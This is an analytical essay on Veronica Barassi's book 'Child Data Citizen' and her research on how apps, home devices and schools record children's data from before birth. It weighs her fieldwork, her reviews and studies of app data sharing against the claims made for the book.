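# Veronica Barassi's "Child Data Citizen": the profiling of children from before birth

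## The book's argument and the project behind it

Veronica Barassi's *Child Data Citizen* examines the digital records that parents, companies and public institutions make of children, and how those records may later affect them. MIT Press published it in December 2020 with the subtitle *How Tech Companies Are Profiling Us from before Birth*. Barassi is an anthropologist and a professor of media and communication at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, and she ran the research behind the book from Goldsmiths, University of London. She argues that today's children are the first generation to undergo datafication from before birth. Datafication means turning everyday life into digital data that others can store, combine and analyse. A fertility app, a search for early pregnancy symptoms or an ultrasound picture on Facebook leaves a data trace, which is a record left by, or about, a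 person when someone uses a digital service. Barassi argues that companies can build such traces into a profile, a set of data and inferences about one person or household, and that insurers, employers or courts may one day use the profile to judge the child.

### From pregnancy apps to a book

In her TEDxMileHigh talk *What tech companies know about your kids*, Barassi dates her interest in the subject to 2015. At the end of that year, while waiting for ethical clearance to begin fieldwork with families, she studied pregnancy apps from her desk. She presented the results in *BabyVeillance?* (2017) as the first stage of a larger project. For each of the ten pregnancy apps that British and American users reviewed most at the start of 2016, she examined who owned it, how its makers promoted it, what its data policy allowed and what its users wrote about it. Most of this was platform analysis,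 the study of a service through its design, policies, promotion and business model.

Barassi was already making the political claim in 2016, when she tied children's data to questions of "digital citizenship" as well as privacy in an online essay, *My child is an anarchist, a feminist, a communist*. In the pregnancy-app article, she later described the apps as the very first technologies for the surveillance of citizens, but she also warned that anyone who saw only surveillance in them would miss their social and cultural complexity.

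Interviews with parents had begun by the summer of 2016, about a year and a half before the main grant started. This grant, a £90,978.40 Mid-Career Fellowship from the British Academy (the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences), ran from January 2018 to June 2019, according to the Academy's case study, *Critical questions about "dystopian futures" being built into data protection laws*. MIT Press's description of the book (2020) refers to a three-year project, which must include work from before the fellowship.

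For the project, Barassi interviewed fifty parents in London and Los Angeles. She also spent eight months on a digital ethnography (close observation, over time, of what people do and say online) of eight families and their "sharenting", parents' habit of sharing photos and information about their children on social media. For two years she kept an autoethnography, a study that draws on the researcher's own life, about the datafication of her family. Her platform analysis grew to include social media, home hubs and educational platforms. Educational platforms seem to have been added late, since *The Child as Datafied Citizen* (Barassi, 2018) still listed two AI toys among the things she was studying and no educational platform.

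Barassi trained as an anthropologist. In a keynote lecture at a UCLA conference in 2018, she explained that anthropologists use ethnography to look for contradictions and surprises and build theory from what they find, rather than to validate hypotheses. This method is good for finding out how families live with data technologies, but it cannot show what happens on companies' servers, which much of her argument concerns.

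### From a data trace to a judgment

"Child Data Citizen" argues that parents and others produce data traces about a child from conception or earlier, through health, education, the home and social media. In its account, companies can join these traces under one identity. The resulting profile can follow the child for life, and other people and institutions use it to judge them.

Barassi observed how early the traces begin partly in her own life. In *Tech Companies Are Profiling Us From Before Birth*, which MIT Press adapted from the book, she recalls being three weeks pregnant on holiday and asking Google whether she could use a hot tub. She found most of her answers on BabyCenter, a parenting website whose data policy she had already studied, so she knew it would pass her data to third parties before she had told her mother she was pregnant. Pregnancy apps collect far more, including the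 conception date, possible names, the number of kicks in the womb and the family's medical history. Barassi does not think the record-keeping itself is new, but companies now hold the records. Her own mother wrote down her feeds and naps in a journal and kept it in a drawer, where nobody outside the family could read it. Most traces from before birth, though, sit in a parent's account and describe a parent's body or worries, and they become data about a particular child only if somebody later connects them to that child.

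Each of the four areas has a chapter in the book, and Barassi could observe much of the activity directly, such as parents logging feeds, posting birthdays and signing up to school apps. The least familiar category is "home life data", her term for the mix of family, household, biometric and contextual data that devices in the home gather. She proposed it in *Home Life Data and Children's Privacy* (2018), a report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. A voice assistant designed for adults also collects data from children in the room, which becomes intertwined with the adults' profiles. Barassi objects that terms and conditions use the phrase "personal data" as if every item belonged to one individual, when much of what a home device gathers does not.

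Parents have very different amounts of say across these areas. A mother can choose not to post a photograph, but she has little choice when a school moves its homework onto an online platform. Barassi calls the second situation "coerced digital participation", meaning that families have to give up data to use services they cannot realistically refuse. In *Coerced Digital Participation*, an essay on the project's website, she compares it with "digital resignation", a term the communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use when people surrender data to get a service they want, while companies cultivate the feeling that they have no alternative. Barassi saw plenty of resignation among the families she studied, but she thought the word too weak to describe the situation of a pupil who refuses the class software or a traveller who refuses fingerprinting at the border. By coercion she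 means that people are forced, without violence, to comply with rules and systems, and are excluded if they refuse.

The economic side of the explanation comes from Shoshana Zuboff, whose term "surveillance capitalism" describes an economy that profits from collecting data on behaviour and predicting it. In *Datafied Citizens in the Age of Coerced Digital Participation*, Barassi (2019) argues that this economy depends on coercing people to take part. Much of the coercion she describes comes from schools, surgeries and government offices, which can require families to hand over data even if these institutions earn nothing from it.

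Accounts of the project differ on whether companies actually combine a child's data traces under one identity or merely could. In the MIT Press article, Barassi writes that companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon "have the potential" to store many kinds of trace under unique ID profiles. The publisher's description of the book says that children's information is "collected, archived, sold, and aggregated into unique profiles", and the British Academy's case study uses nearly the same phrase. Barassi's evidence fits the weaker claim better. She drew on privacy policies, business models and patent applications. Privacy policies set out what a company allows itself to do, and patent applications describe what it has thought of, but neither records what happened to any one child's data. Writing about home devices in 2018, Barassi said that we do not know what algorithms are doing with the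 mixture of data. She also relies on a 2014 report by the US Federal Trade Commission about data brokers, companies that gather personal data from many sources and sell it or the inferences they draw from it. The report describes brokers assembling composites from scattered details, but it concerns consumers in general. The claim that companies combine children's traces is therefore best read as an inference from documents.

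The claim that a profile will last a lifetime is a prediction, and in 2020 it could hardly have been anything else. What to Expect, one of the pregnancy apps in Barassi's sample, came out in 2009, so a child whose mother used it in the app's first year was ten or eleven when the book appeared. Barassi usually words the claim cautiously. In *Artificial Intelligence, Data Privacy and the Datafied Citizen* (2021), she writes that the traces "may follow" children throughout their lives. She is more tentative still in the MIT Press article, leaving open whether data companies know children's exact ages and have the technology to track them as they grow.

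The last step, judgment, is partly current practice and partly a forecast. Banks, insurers, recruiters, police forces and courts already use data to make decisions about people. Barassi draws on reports by other researchers and journalists for this. In the TEDx talk, she says of her own daughters that the data of today "may be used to judge them in the future". Existing practice makes that forecast reasonable but does not confirm it. Her 2018 chapter also describes a simpler kind of judgment, in which a head teacher or an employer looks a person up and draws conclusions. This requires only information that somebody can find, not a broker or a unique ID, so the point would hold even if the claims about joined and lifelong profiles turned out to be wrong.

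### Why "citizen"

Barassi noticed that the Federal Trade Commission's report called everyone in the brokers' files a "consumer", although the files held voter registrations and bankruptcies as well as purchases. She thought the word was too narrow, since people whose profiles include their religion, ethnicity or political affiliation have more at stake than which advertisements they will see. She argues in her 2019 article that private and public bodies now profile people as consumers and citizens at the same time.

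Barassi's idea of citizenship starts from a debate that had little to do with children. As Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen (2017) explain in *Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society*, digital citizenship usually means that people enact their role in society through digital technology. They argue that pervasive data collection complicates this hopeful definition, because people are digital citizens not only through what they do but also through the traces that everything they do leaves. Barassi extends this argument to children. Other scholars, notably Amanda Third and Philippa Collin, had written about children as citizens who act online and challenge the adult world there. But an unborn child does not act. Parents, doctors and later teachers produce its traces and agree to the terms on its behalf, so it acquires a public record before it can have a view of it. Barassi uses the term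 "datafied citizen" for a person whose data traces represent and describe them in public life, whether or not they chose to produce those traces.

Barassi uses "citizen" very broadly. She groups decisions about insurance premiums and job applications with those of courts and police, because they all settle a person's standing in society and the person should be able to contest them. A higher premium or a failed job application is not legally a loss of citizenship, and a lawyer would probably treat both as matters of consumer protection or discrimination law.

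### The messy record

The closest earlier work to Barassi's is Lupton and Williamson's 2017 article *The datafied child*, which surveys the monitoring of children from the womb through the school years. Barassi thinks it maps the technologies successfully, but she finds its central idea of the child as a "data assemblage" too neat. In people's homes, she found that datafication was not linear, cohesive or even rational. Parents entered feeding times carelessly, gave up on an app when it became too much work, or used small tactics to protect their children's privacy. A single child's data could support several contradictory stories.

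If that is right, misjudgment matters as much as lost privacy, because a profile made from half-kept logs and a shared household device may be false, and an institution may act on it anyway. Barassi therefore prefers the term "data justice", by which she means asking whether a profile represents a person fairly and accurately and whether they can find out how it was made, as well as the older question of who may see the data.

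Barassi's argument combines two complaints. The first is that the data are bad. A company might respond by collecting better data, which would mean more surveillance of families. The second, stronger complaint is that no data would be good enough. In her TEDx talk, Barassi accepts the use of predictive software to forecast the course of a disease, but denies that it can profile people objectively, because they think one thing and say the opposite, and because the designers of any algorithm build their own culture into it. Only the second complaint rules out the company's response, but it is much harder to prove, since a bank can guess better than chance who will repay a loan without having an accurate picture of the borrower.

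The messiness also complicates Barassi's own argument. Contradictory, badly labelled data are hard to combine into one profile and hard to keep linked to the right child for decades. The more disorder she finds in family life, the less likely it is that a child's data will form the single lifelong dossier in the publisher's description, rather than partial and mistaken records held by different parties. In the 2018 keynote she asked what kind of knowledge anyone could produce from such inaccurate traces, and answered that we don't know yet.

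### A political remedy

Barassi said in the TEDx talk that the problem is "about systems, not individuals", and she does not tell parents to stop posting photographs. This follows from the idea of coercion, since a family cannot opt out of a system that its school and doctor have already joined. She cites a 2008 calculation by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor that reading the privacy policy of every website an average American visited would take about 201 hours a year. She also cites the sociologist Janet Vertesi, who tried to hide her pregnancy from online trackers in 2014 and had to use Tor, a browser that conceals its user's identity, to read BabyCenter. Vertesi wrote that the effort made her look like a criminal.

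Barassi therefore considers consent the wrong foundation for the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation falls short because companies track families legally, with consent that parents often cannot withhold. She is also sceptical of the "right to be forgotten". In its fact sheet, the European Commission says that children must not be stuck for life with the consequences of data they once made accessible, but it also allows companies to keep the data for as long as a contract or legal obligation requires.

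Barassi instead calls for a collective response. She wants governments to recognise data rights as human rights, and institutions and organisations to press together for non-discrimination and people's freedom to represent themselves. These are mostly statements of principle, and she says little about what a statute would contain. She was more specific in her report to the Information Commissioner's Office, where she called for a review of how home life data affects children's privacy and asked the regulator to make the concept of home life data central to future debates on children's data protection. Gus Hosein, the executive director of the campaign group Privacy International, co-signed the report.

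## Fieldwork with families in London and Los Angeles, and its reception

Barassi's evidence about family life comes mostly from fifty interviews with parents. She also studied the social media of eight families and took notes on her own household. Her 2018 chapter mentions two focus groups as well, and lists nine months of social media work instead of the book's eight. The children in the study were aged 0 to 13, and the parents' names below are pseudonyms.

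In the interviews, Barassi asked parents to imagine what stories other people could build about their child from the information they had shared, and how those stories might affect the child as a future citizen. She based her point about contradictory stories on their answers. Such stories might present the same child as a consumer, for instance, or as a political or class subject. The exercise is a good way to learn what parents can foresee and what worries them, but it isn't evidence that any company holds the profiles they imagine.

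### Gradual change and sudden shock

In 2017 Barassi asked Mike, a father of two in Los Angeles, whether he could picture the data flowing out of his family's life. He laughed and guessed at "massive amounts; unimaginable amounts". Mike thought companies and institutions had been pushing people to produce more data for about ten years, and he had noticed the change more than five years before the interview. A few months later, in London, Dan told her nearly the same story. He said every shop, bank and organisation had pressed him to download an app or register. He felt he had noticed this earlier than most people because he had worked in information technology for the advertising business before leaving to look after his two children.

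Alexandra, a Hungarian immigrant on a low income in London, had a harder time. Her bank was closing its branches, so she had ended up with online banking, which she barely understood. She found the daily emails from her children's school useful, but did not use the online payment system it was setting up for meals and trips. She sometimes waited four or five weeks for a doctor's appointment that she could have had sooner by booking online. She was sure she could learn all this if someone sat down and explained it to her.

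Mariana, a Mexican immigrant and widow who worked as a cleaner in Los Angeles, did not use email or a smartphone until 2017, when her youngest children's school began to rely on an online platform for homework and messages. She felt she had to learn to use it to support them. Once online, she discovered how much her children were posting about themselves. She told Barassi that it was shocking and she did not know what to do.

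Barassi attributes the difference to social inequality. She argues that educated parents with high incomes experienced datafication as a gradual change, while poorer or less educated parents experienced it as a shock. But these four parents also differ in other ways. Mike and Dan are fathers, while the other two are mothers and immigrants. Dan had also learned how advertisers use data in his old job. The accounts are recollections, so they show when each parent noticed the change, which may not be when it reached them.

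Another of Barassi's interviewees complicates the contrast. Alicia lived in a wealthy part of Los Angeles and had worked in advertising and marketing. She told Barassi in 2016 that the change had at first been slow and almost imperceptible, but that in the previous two years she had suddenly realised she could not join a service without giving up personal information. Her wealth and inside knowledge did not prevent this sudden realisation, but they did mean that she understood what companies were doing with the data, whereas Alexandra was still struggling to use the services. The four cases are therefore better evidence that the burden of coping with datafication is unequal than that rich and poor families experience it at different speeds.

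Attitudes to privacy also differed. Mike would have preferred his family's data to be private but felt he had nothing to hide, a view Barassi heard from many other parents. Mariana found "the data out there" frightening because she could see how it might harm her and her family.

### Parents who love their data, and parents who tire of it

Not every parent wanted less tracking. Katie, the mother of a 13-year-old and a six-month-old, told Barassi that she loved data "when it comes to everything", and she was grateful for the baby-tracking app that helped her run the household. Barassi had seen the same attachment in the 3,570 user comments she analysed for her study of pregnancy apps. When a March 2016 update to one app lost many users' records, users complained in large numbers. One woman wrote "Shame on you!" after losing her record of her baby's kicks.

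Barassi draws on anthropological writing about the fetish to explain parents' attachment to these records, which she does not treat as an irrational obsession. According to this writing, people become attached to objects because the objects embody their relationships with others. During her own first pregnancy, Barassi photographed her body every week and saved screenshots of her sister's and friends' faces as she told them the news over Skype. When her computer crashed and she thought the pictures were gone, she was angry and upset. Such attachment explains why advice to stop recording would fail with many parents, even when nobody was forcing them to record.

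Pia lived in a middle-class neighbourhood of Los Angeles with her partner and their nine-month-old baby. The two mothers had used pregnancy apps and then baby apps, and at first they liked being able to share information about feeds and sleep. After a while using the apps became "too much work", and what they entered was messy and inaccurate, so their log would have misled anyone who read it as a record of the baby's routine. Barassi found that parents mostly did not use such technologies as the designers intended, and she takes Pia's experience as a warning about any profile built on family data. But Pia's case shows only that the data were poor. A company might have drawn a false conclusion about the baby from the log, discarded it after noticing the gaps, or done nothing with it.

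### How much choice schools leave

Barassi opened her 2018 keynote with three stories about schools. Ana, a mother of two boys in Los Angeles, was delighted with her elder son's new school and showed Barassi its app, which let her follow his absences and performance and exchange pictures. Barassi asked whether she had read the terms and conditions or knew how the school's supplier would use the data. Ana laughed, said of course not, and asked what choice she would have had.

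Jay, a grandfather and entrepreneur, sat on a school's board of trustees and worried about pupils' data. He told Barassi that the school had little choice either, since its budget forced it to choose software by quality and price rather than by the fairness of the data policy. If he is right, the head teacher who hears a parent's complaint also feels trapped. His account suggests that a school could choose differently if it had more money or if the law set a minimum standard for every supplier, neither of which parents can provide themselves.

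In South London, Liz and her husband had decided to share nothing about their two girls on social media. Before the school play, they were among the few parents who refused to sign a form allowing the audience to take photographs, because they expected the pictures to end up online. Other parents at the school challenged them. Unlike Ana, Liz had a real opportunity to say no, and the pressure on her came from neighbours who wanted pictures of their own children.

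Sharenting is difficult to treat as a private decision, because one family's photograph of a school play contains other families' children. A different kind of post first caught Barassi's attention. Parents were attaching political messages to their children, including open criticism of the government, and she thought they were defining who their children were, which people normally do for themselves. But she came to regard the public debate about sharenting as a distraction. In a 2022 interview, Response-ability.tech's *Anthropology and artificial intelligence*, she called sharenting a very tiny part of data collection and objected to an "individualistic" approach that blamed parents.

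### Coerced or resigned?

Barassi's main conclusion from the fieldwork is that families are coerced into digital participation, not merely resigned to it. One could test whether "coerced" is the right word by asking what each parent would have lost by refusing.

Barassi's best-known example is a weak one. In Los Angeles in 2017, after more than an hour in traffic with a four-year-old and a baby, she reached the counter of an indoor play area in a shopping mall. The employee asked for the children's names and dates of birth, the family's home address, and her phone number and email. When Barassi asked why, the employee said it was for insurance and that the only way to opt out was not to buy a ticket. There was a long queue behind her, and her daughter had already taken off her shoes and was waving to her friends. Barassi handed over the details without reading the terms, and described the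 episode in her fieldnotes that evening.

Barassi defines coercion as complying because refusal would mean exclusion, so the play area qualifies. But the family stood to lose an afternoon with friends. If that is coercion, so is any shop's demand for an email address, and the word no longer separates serious cases from trivial ones. Barassi's own account of that day uses the rival term, resignation, when she writes that she "resigned to give up the data of my children".

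Mariana, by contrast, could not have followed her children's homework or the school's messages if she had stayed offline, and she could not look for another school as easily as for another play area. Alexandra's case lies in between. She could and did pay for school meals without the online system, but avoiding online booking at the doctor's could mean waiting weeks. "Coerced" describes a family best when an essential service has moved online and is no longer available any other way. "Pressured" would be more accurate when the offline option still exists but has become slow or awkward, though the pressure is greatest on people like Alexandra who find the online system difficult.

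Janet Vertesi's attempt to hide her 2014 pregnancy from online trackers raises a different problem, because nobody required her to disclose anything. As Barassi retells it, Vertesi knew that companies track pregnant women more than other users, because they consider identifying one pregnant woman worth as much as knowing the age, sex and location of up to 200 people. Her precautions made her look like a rude relative, an inconsiderate friend and eventually a bad citizen. Barassi infers that women in Vertesi's position cannot avoid being tracked. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that avoiding tracking takes technical skill and a willingness to offend people, which is more than most expectant mothers could be asked to manage.

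Most parents do not try to hide as Vertesi did, because they do not know whom they would be hiding from. Barassi told her audience in 2018 that very few of the families knew about data brokers or profiling, and that parents often said they did not mind if an app used their information for advertising. "Resigned" does not describe such parents well, because it implies that they know roughly what they are giving up, and "coerced" is a strange word for an exchange they have not noticed.

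Consent forms do little to inform parents. The great majority of those Barassi interviewed did not read terms and conditions, because they lacked time and refusing meant losing the service. In September 2018 she tried to find out what agreeing would involve when she opened an article on an Italian magazine's website. The site offered her a list of the companies that would receive data about her visit. She counted 439 privacy policies, and a parent who clicks "accept" on such a list gives permission only in a legal sense.

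Barassi also describes both parents and children as "coerced". In most of her examples, institutions coerce parents. But her 2018 chapter describes parents like Alicia as "co-participant in coercing children's digital participation", since they accept the terms and post the photographs. The abstract of her 2019 article also says that children are coerced through traces that other people produce without their consent. "Resignation" is the wrong word for an infant, because a baby cannot resign itself to anything. But parents make nearly all of a baby's decisions without its consent, and people do not usually call that coercion. Saying that parents help coerce their children is also hard to reconcile with her refusal to blame parents.

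### What parents could not tell her

Fifty interviews in two large cities can show that datafication burdens some families more than others, and how, but not what share of British or American parents feel as Mariana did. Barassi's "great majority" who skip the terms and conditions is a majority of her interviewees. Parents who had never heard of data brokers also could not tell her what brokers did with their children's records. The British Academy's case study nevertheless includes among the project's main findings that children are turned into data subjects on the basis of predictions that are often "biased and inaccurate", although the fieldwork found inaccurate inputs and did not observe the predictions themselves.

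The published cases include very little from the children. Mariana, for example, reports with alarm that hers were always on their phones or tablets. The children might have told Barassi that they knew who could see their posts, or that they had no idea. Many of the children in the project were too young to interview, but a 13-year-old is old enough to discuss a homework platform.

*Are Children Well-Supported by Their Parents Concerning Online Privacy Risks* (2018), a study by other researchers from about the same time, combined an online survey with joint interviews of parents and children that lasted up to an hour. The researchers gave each child three hypothetical scenarios about apps collecting personal data, then showed the child how to check the permissions on their own device and asked how they felt about what their favourite apps could access. At the end of that session, the parents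 commented on their children's answers. The children also spent five minutes exploring a tool that displayed where mobile apps send information, and the researchers then asked how they felt about various companies collecting their data. Finally, the researchers asked the parents open questions about the technology and legal support available for protecting their children's privacy online.

This procedure gives a child something concrete to react to, which matters because data sharing is hard to see. The researchers acknowledged that a child may answer differently with a parent in the room. Even so, the procedure can reveal disagreements between parent and child that an interview with the parent alone cannot.

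### Reviews and the Italian book

The most prominent review of "Child Data Citizen" appeared in *Science* in December 2020, the month the book was published. In it, Kate Eichhorn called the book "a timely wake-up call" for anyone who cares for and about children. She highlighted Barassi's training in anthropology and described "datafied parenting" as increasingly complex and compromising. Barassi (2021) quoted the "wake-up call" passage on the project's website, in *First review on Science*, and was pleased that the review featured anthropology so prominently. Other journal reviews of the English book are hard to find, so there is little published criticism of its methods from specialists in surveillance or childhood.

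*Pregnancy and baby apps, smart home devices*, a post on the anthropology blog antropologi.info, welcomed anthropologists' engagement with surveillance capitalism and praised the project's website as informative, but the blog's author could not find practical tips there on tools and alternatives. The omission is consistent with Barassi's argument. In a passage of the introduction that the blog quotes, she says she wants to empower parents to seek legal change. A list of private browsers would not have helped Mariana with the school's platform, though some readers would have found it useful.

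Barassi's second book on the subject, *I figli dell'algoritmo* ("The Children of the Algorithm"), drew more discussion. Luiss University Press published it in Italian in November 2021, and it is a new work rather than a translation. Barassi had fieldwork material that had not fitted into the first book, and the pandemic had given her more to write about. After five years of research on children's data, she had no choice but to create a Google Classroom account for her daughter.

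Fondazione Bassetti, a foundation in Milan concerned with responsible innovation, published a favourable review. The reviewer found Barassi's arguments rich, rigorous and effective, and thought her most original step was to apply questions of data justice to the family, because this shows why privacy cannot be only an individual matter. But the reviewer describes the parents Barassi interviewed as almost always aware of the risks and trading their privacy for free services that work well, whereas she said in her 2018 keynote that very few knew about data brokers or profiling. Perhaps parents sensed a general risk without knowing how the business worked. The difference matters for policy because people who knowingly accept the bargain need better options, while those unaware of it first need to be told.

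The sharpest objection came at a public discussion of the Italian book in Milan in May 2022. According to Pellizzone's (2022) summary for the foundation, its president, Piero Bassetti, argued that the real problem was profiling itself, which he considered the gravest possible injury to freedom. Barassi did not go that far, replying that profiling is a human process and that she does it herself when she pieces together information about a babysitter to protect her children. She was concerned instead that people now teach machines to classify the world using categories that come from a particular culture and are not objective.

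She illustrated this with one of her own school reports, in which her teachers wrote that she was very distracted and had no academic gifts. She conceded that this had been true at the time, but argued that people change and behave differently in different settings, so an accurate judgment can later become misleading. The example is a good argument against permanent records, but it does not fully answer Bassetti, because the teachers' categories were no more objective than a machine's, and Barassi would presumably not abolish school reports. To explain why a machine's judgment is worse, she needs to rely on how widely it spreads, how long it lasts and how hard it is to challenge.

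An audience member suggested that "fair" profiling might instead benefit the person profiled. Pellizzone records the reply that profiling does not yet work at the level of the individual, and that sorting people into categories reinforces the biases of an unequal society. Another speaker returned to the babysitter and said that a parent has to trust somebody at some point, however much information is available.

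### The TED talk and later scholarship

Barassi's TED talk has brought her argument to far more people than any review has. It had over two million views by April 2022, according to Response-ability.tech. She told the site that she gave the talk out of a sense of responsibility, and that anthropologists tend to regard public work as superficial. She admitted that this criticism is partly justified when someone condenses three or four years of ethnographic work into ten minutes, but she thought a scholar could do both public and academic work.

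Shortening Barassi's message changed it in at least one place. According to the podcast description of *What tech companies know about your kids*, Barassi urges parents to look twice at terms and conditions instead of blindly accepting them, and to demand protections. Her fieldwork suggests that looking twice would achieve very little. Ana would still have needed the school's app, and when Barassi questioned the employee at the play area, she learned only that she could not buy a ticket if she opted out.

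Childhood researchers have mostly taken up the idea that datafication starts before birth. Siibak (2021), in *Children's data and privacy*, cites Barassi and earlier work by Tama Leaver for this point, and reaches a conclusion similar to Barassi's, that the burden of protecting privacy cannot rest on young people, parents and teachers. Lupton and Williamson had pointed out in 2017 that there was little research on the surveillance of children, and Smith, Shade and colleagues, in *Children as Data Subjects*, list Barassi's book among several responses to that gap. Teachers have also used her work, and a privacy-literacy collection with a contributor from Penn State University Libraries includes her 2019 article on coerced participation.

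The closest successor is *Datafied Childhoods*, by the media scholars Giovanna Mascheroni and Andra Siibak. According to Fondazione Bassetti's *Datafied childhoods* (2024), they too argue that data collected from birth or even gestation can affect a child's future. They distinguish between allocative harms, in which a person loses an opportunity or a resource, and representational harms, in which a system misdescribes a person or group. This distinction would make Barassi's account more precise, since she tends to treat a false description and a lost job as the same kind of harm. Osljak, reviewing the book from the University of Ljubljana, praised Mascheroni and Siibak for avoiding technological determinism, the assumption that technology alone determines how people live. Barassi is open to the charge of determinism when she describes the tracking of families as unavoidable, but much less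 so when she writes about Pia, whose messy log was not what the app's designers had intended.

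## What apps, home devices and school platforms collect and share

The parents Barassi interviewed could describe what they typed into an app or signed for a school, but not where the information went next. To find out, Barassi read what companies publish about themselves, mainly their privacy policies. Other researchers have since recorded the data that software sends, including what four of the pregnancy apps in her sample send.

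### The pregnancy apps' policies

Barassi (2017) chose her ten apps using two analytics services, SearchMan and App Annie, because results from such services often conflict. She also compared the selection with the top-rated apps on the parenting site Netmums. The article lists the ten apps as twelve titles, apparently because two of them came in two versions. What to Expect had 76,507 reviews from British and American users, and the least reviewed app had about a thousand.

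Most of the companies told users that they would share personal information with "third parties", "partners" or "contractors". They did not explain what this sharing involved, how many recipients there were or what those recipients did. In February 2016, the terms of BabyCentre, the British site of BabyCenter, allowed it to combine a user's name and address with other data it had collected. It could also give identifiable details to contractors and, if the user had asked for offers, to selected partners. BabyBump, a smaller app, promised not to rent or sell such details without express consent. Barassi could not see how users would give that consent, and assumed that accepting the terms counted. She may have been right, but the company could also have asked for consent separately.

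Opting out of tracking was difficult. BabyCentre's link took Barassi to a page run by the software company Adobe, where she had to scroll down to find a yellow button. She learned from a further page that the button worked only for one browser on one computer, and only until the user deleted her cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning visitor. The button stopped the browser from sharing information but did not limit what BabyCentre itself shared. Barassi found no instructions for opting out of tracking inside the phone app. Some companies also left it to users to keep checking whether the terms had changed.

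In the clause that matters most for Barassi's argument, BabyCentre stated that it did not knowingly collect identifiable information from children under 13, but that it might collect information about children and babies from their parents. The rule covered only young users, so it gave unborn children no protection. Barassi also reads the clause as making parents responsible for the data. But the sentence she quotes makes them responsible for how they interpret and use the service's "information or suggestions", which sounds more like a disclaimer about parenting advice.

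Barassi warned against treating pregnancy apps as all alike. Johnson & Johnson owned BabyCenter, while What to Expect grew out of a 1984 book and had several sponsors. Ovia began when one of its founders, who was trying to get pregnant, developed an algorithm to monitor ovulation. Users also noticed differences, and many British reviewers found the apps too American.

The user comments contain some of the article's best evidence of what companies did, rather than what they reserved the right to do. One British reviewer had changed her notification settings three times without stopping the emails, and advised others to register with a fake address. An American woman wrote in 2013 that she had miscarried months earlier and was still receiving updates on the baby's growth. She had repeatedly clicked the unsubscribe links and finally blocked the sender. Barassi acknowledged that comments reveal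 little about the people who write them. She also gives the number of comments as 3,570 in most places but 3,750 in one. She wrote that nobody could know whether the data would be lost or end up in a child's digital profile.

### Homes, patents and classrooms

Barassi submitted her report on home life data to the Information Commissioner's Office on 18 September 2018, when the regulator was gathering evidence for a design code for online services that children are likely to use. Her main example was Household Profiles, a feature that lets a family share Amazon services and add up to four children. According to *Call for smart home devices to bake in privacy safeguards for kids*, a TechCrunch story republished by RICentral, Barassi searched Amazon's British and American privacy policies and could not find a full explanation of how the company used children's data. The page for creating a profile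 had no link to Amazon's separate notice on children's privacy. The reporter added that this notice did not specifically cover a child whose voice a device picks up in passing. Amazon had not answered the reporter's questions when the story appeared.

Barassi concluded that she could not tell "how this company archives and sells my home life data". Her search supports the complaint about archiving, but she assumes that the company sells the data. Her failure to find an explanation is not evidence that it does.

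She also looked at how companies classify voices and faces. Privacy policies tended to put all such data under the heading "biometric" without separating children's from adults', she wrote in a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *Report warns of smart home tech impact on children's privacy*. A company that does not separate them may be unable to apply special rules to a child's recordings. Barassi also noticed that firms showed children in advertisements for devices not officially aimed at children. Later research by a scholar named Sun, as described by the University of Michigan, also found that smart-home companies' marketing shows children near the products, while most of the companies state that they do not direct them at under-13s or knowingly collect children's data.

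This confusion persisted in May 2026, when a survey of 2,080 British adults found that only 14% clearly understood how their smart devices collect and use personal data, although 97% owned at least one (ICO, *Think your smart toaster is just making toast?*, 2026).

Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, studied patent applications that Google and Amazon had filed for home devices. One described how a system could recommend a television programme after detecting a book on somebody's bedside table. TechRadar's *Amazon Echo and Google Home patents show the power they have* describes another, in which an Amazon speaker would listen to conversations for phrases that reveal an interest in a product. Consumer Watchdog cautioned that a company may never build what it applies to patent, but added that the applications behind the Kindle had once seemed outlandish.

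Barassi's own platform analysis covers education in the least depth, and she seems to have added it late. Her best-known claims about pupils' data rely on other people's work. *What tech companies know about your kids* cites a 2018 *New York Times* report that data from online college-planning services, used by millions of American high-school pupils, had reached educational data brokers. It also describes research at Fordham University, which found brokers profiling children as young as two by ethnicity, affluence and social awkwardness, and selling the profiles with names and home addresses. The researchers asked one broker for a list of girls aged 14 and 15 who were interested in family planning services, and the broker agreed to supply it.

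This is stronger evidence than a policy because it records how a seller responded to a buyer. It does not establish where the broker would have found the names or whether the list would have been accurate. It also concerns questionnaires and brokers, so it cannot show that a homework platform such as Mariana's sold anything.

### Recording what software sends

Lawyers have good reason to write privacy policies that permit more data sharing than the company currently does, and software can share more than the policy discloses. Huckvale, Torous and Larsen (2019), in *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps*, examined 36 leading apps for depression and quitting smoking. They found that 29 sent data to services run by Facebook or Google, but only 12 accurately disclosed this in a privacy policy. A researcher who relied on documents, as Barassi did, could therefore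 overestimate sharing by some apps and miss it in others.

Researchers can check what an app shares by installing it, entering invented details and recording what leaves the phone. *Data sharing practices of medicines related apps and the mobile ecosystem* (Grundy, Chiu and colleagues, 2019), the health-app study that Barassi cites most often, used a careful version of this method. The team ran each app 14 times with the same invented user to learn what its normal traffic looked like. They then changed one detail, such as the user's location, and ran the app again, repeating this step for 28 kinds of information. The University of Sydney's *Data sharing by popular health apps is "routine", research finds* (2019) explains that if the new detail turned up in the outgoing data, the team knew what the app was sending and to whom.

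In the test, 17 of 24 apps sent user data. The researchers added two more whose developers disclosed sharing in their privacy policies, which brought the total to the 19 that Barassi quotes. The 55 recipients included the apps' own developers and firms that only stored data, but 37 of them collected or analysed it for purposes including advertising. The apps most often sent fairly ordinary data, such as the device's name, its operating system, browsing behaviour and an email address, though a few also sent a user's list of medicines.

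Grundy and colleagues compiled the figure of 216 further organisations from the websites and policies of the companies that received data, where those companies advertised whom they could share it with. They called this onward sharing hypothetical, and their calculation of how far data might spread assumed that one person used every app in the sample. In her MIT Press article, Barassi writes that the third parties "shared user data with 216 fourth parties", and in her TED talk she adds that advertising companies and credit agencies may already hold data on babies. The study supports neither statement, because the researchers did not observe the onward sharing and the apps were about medicines. They excluded an app called "Pregnancy Calendar" because its name was unrelated to their subject.

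### School software and toys

In 2022, Human Rights Watch published the best-known technical study of school platforms. The organisation examined more than 160 products that governments had recommended for online learning during the pandemic, and concluded that about nine in ten put children's rights at risk. That share included products that were able to monitor children as well as those that did. The study still went well beyond what Barassi could learn from terms and conditions.

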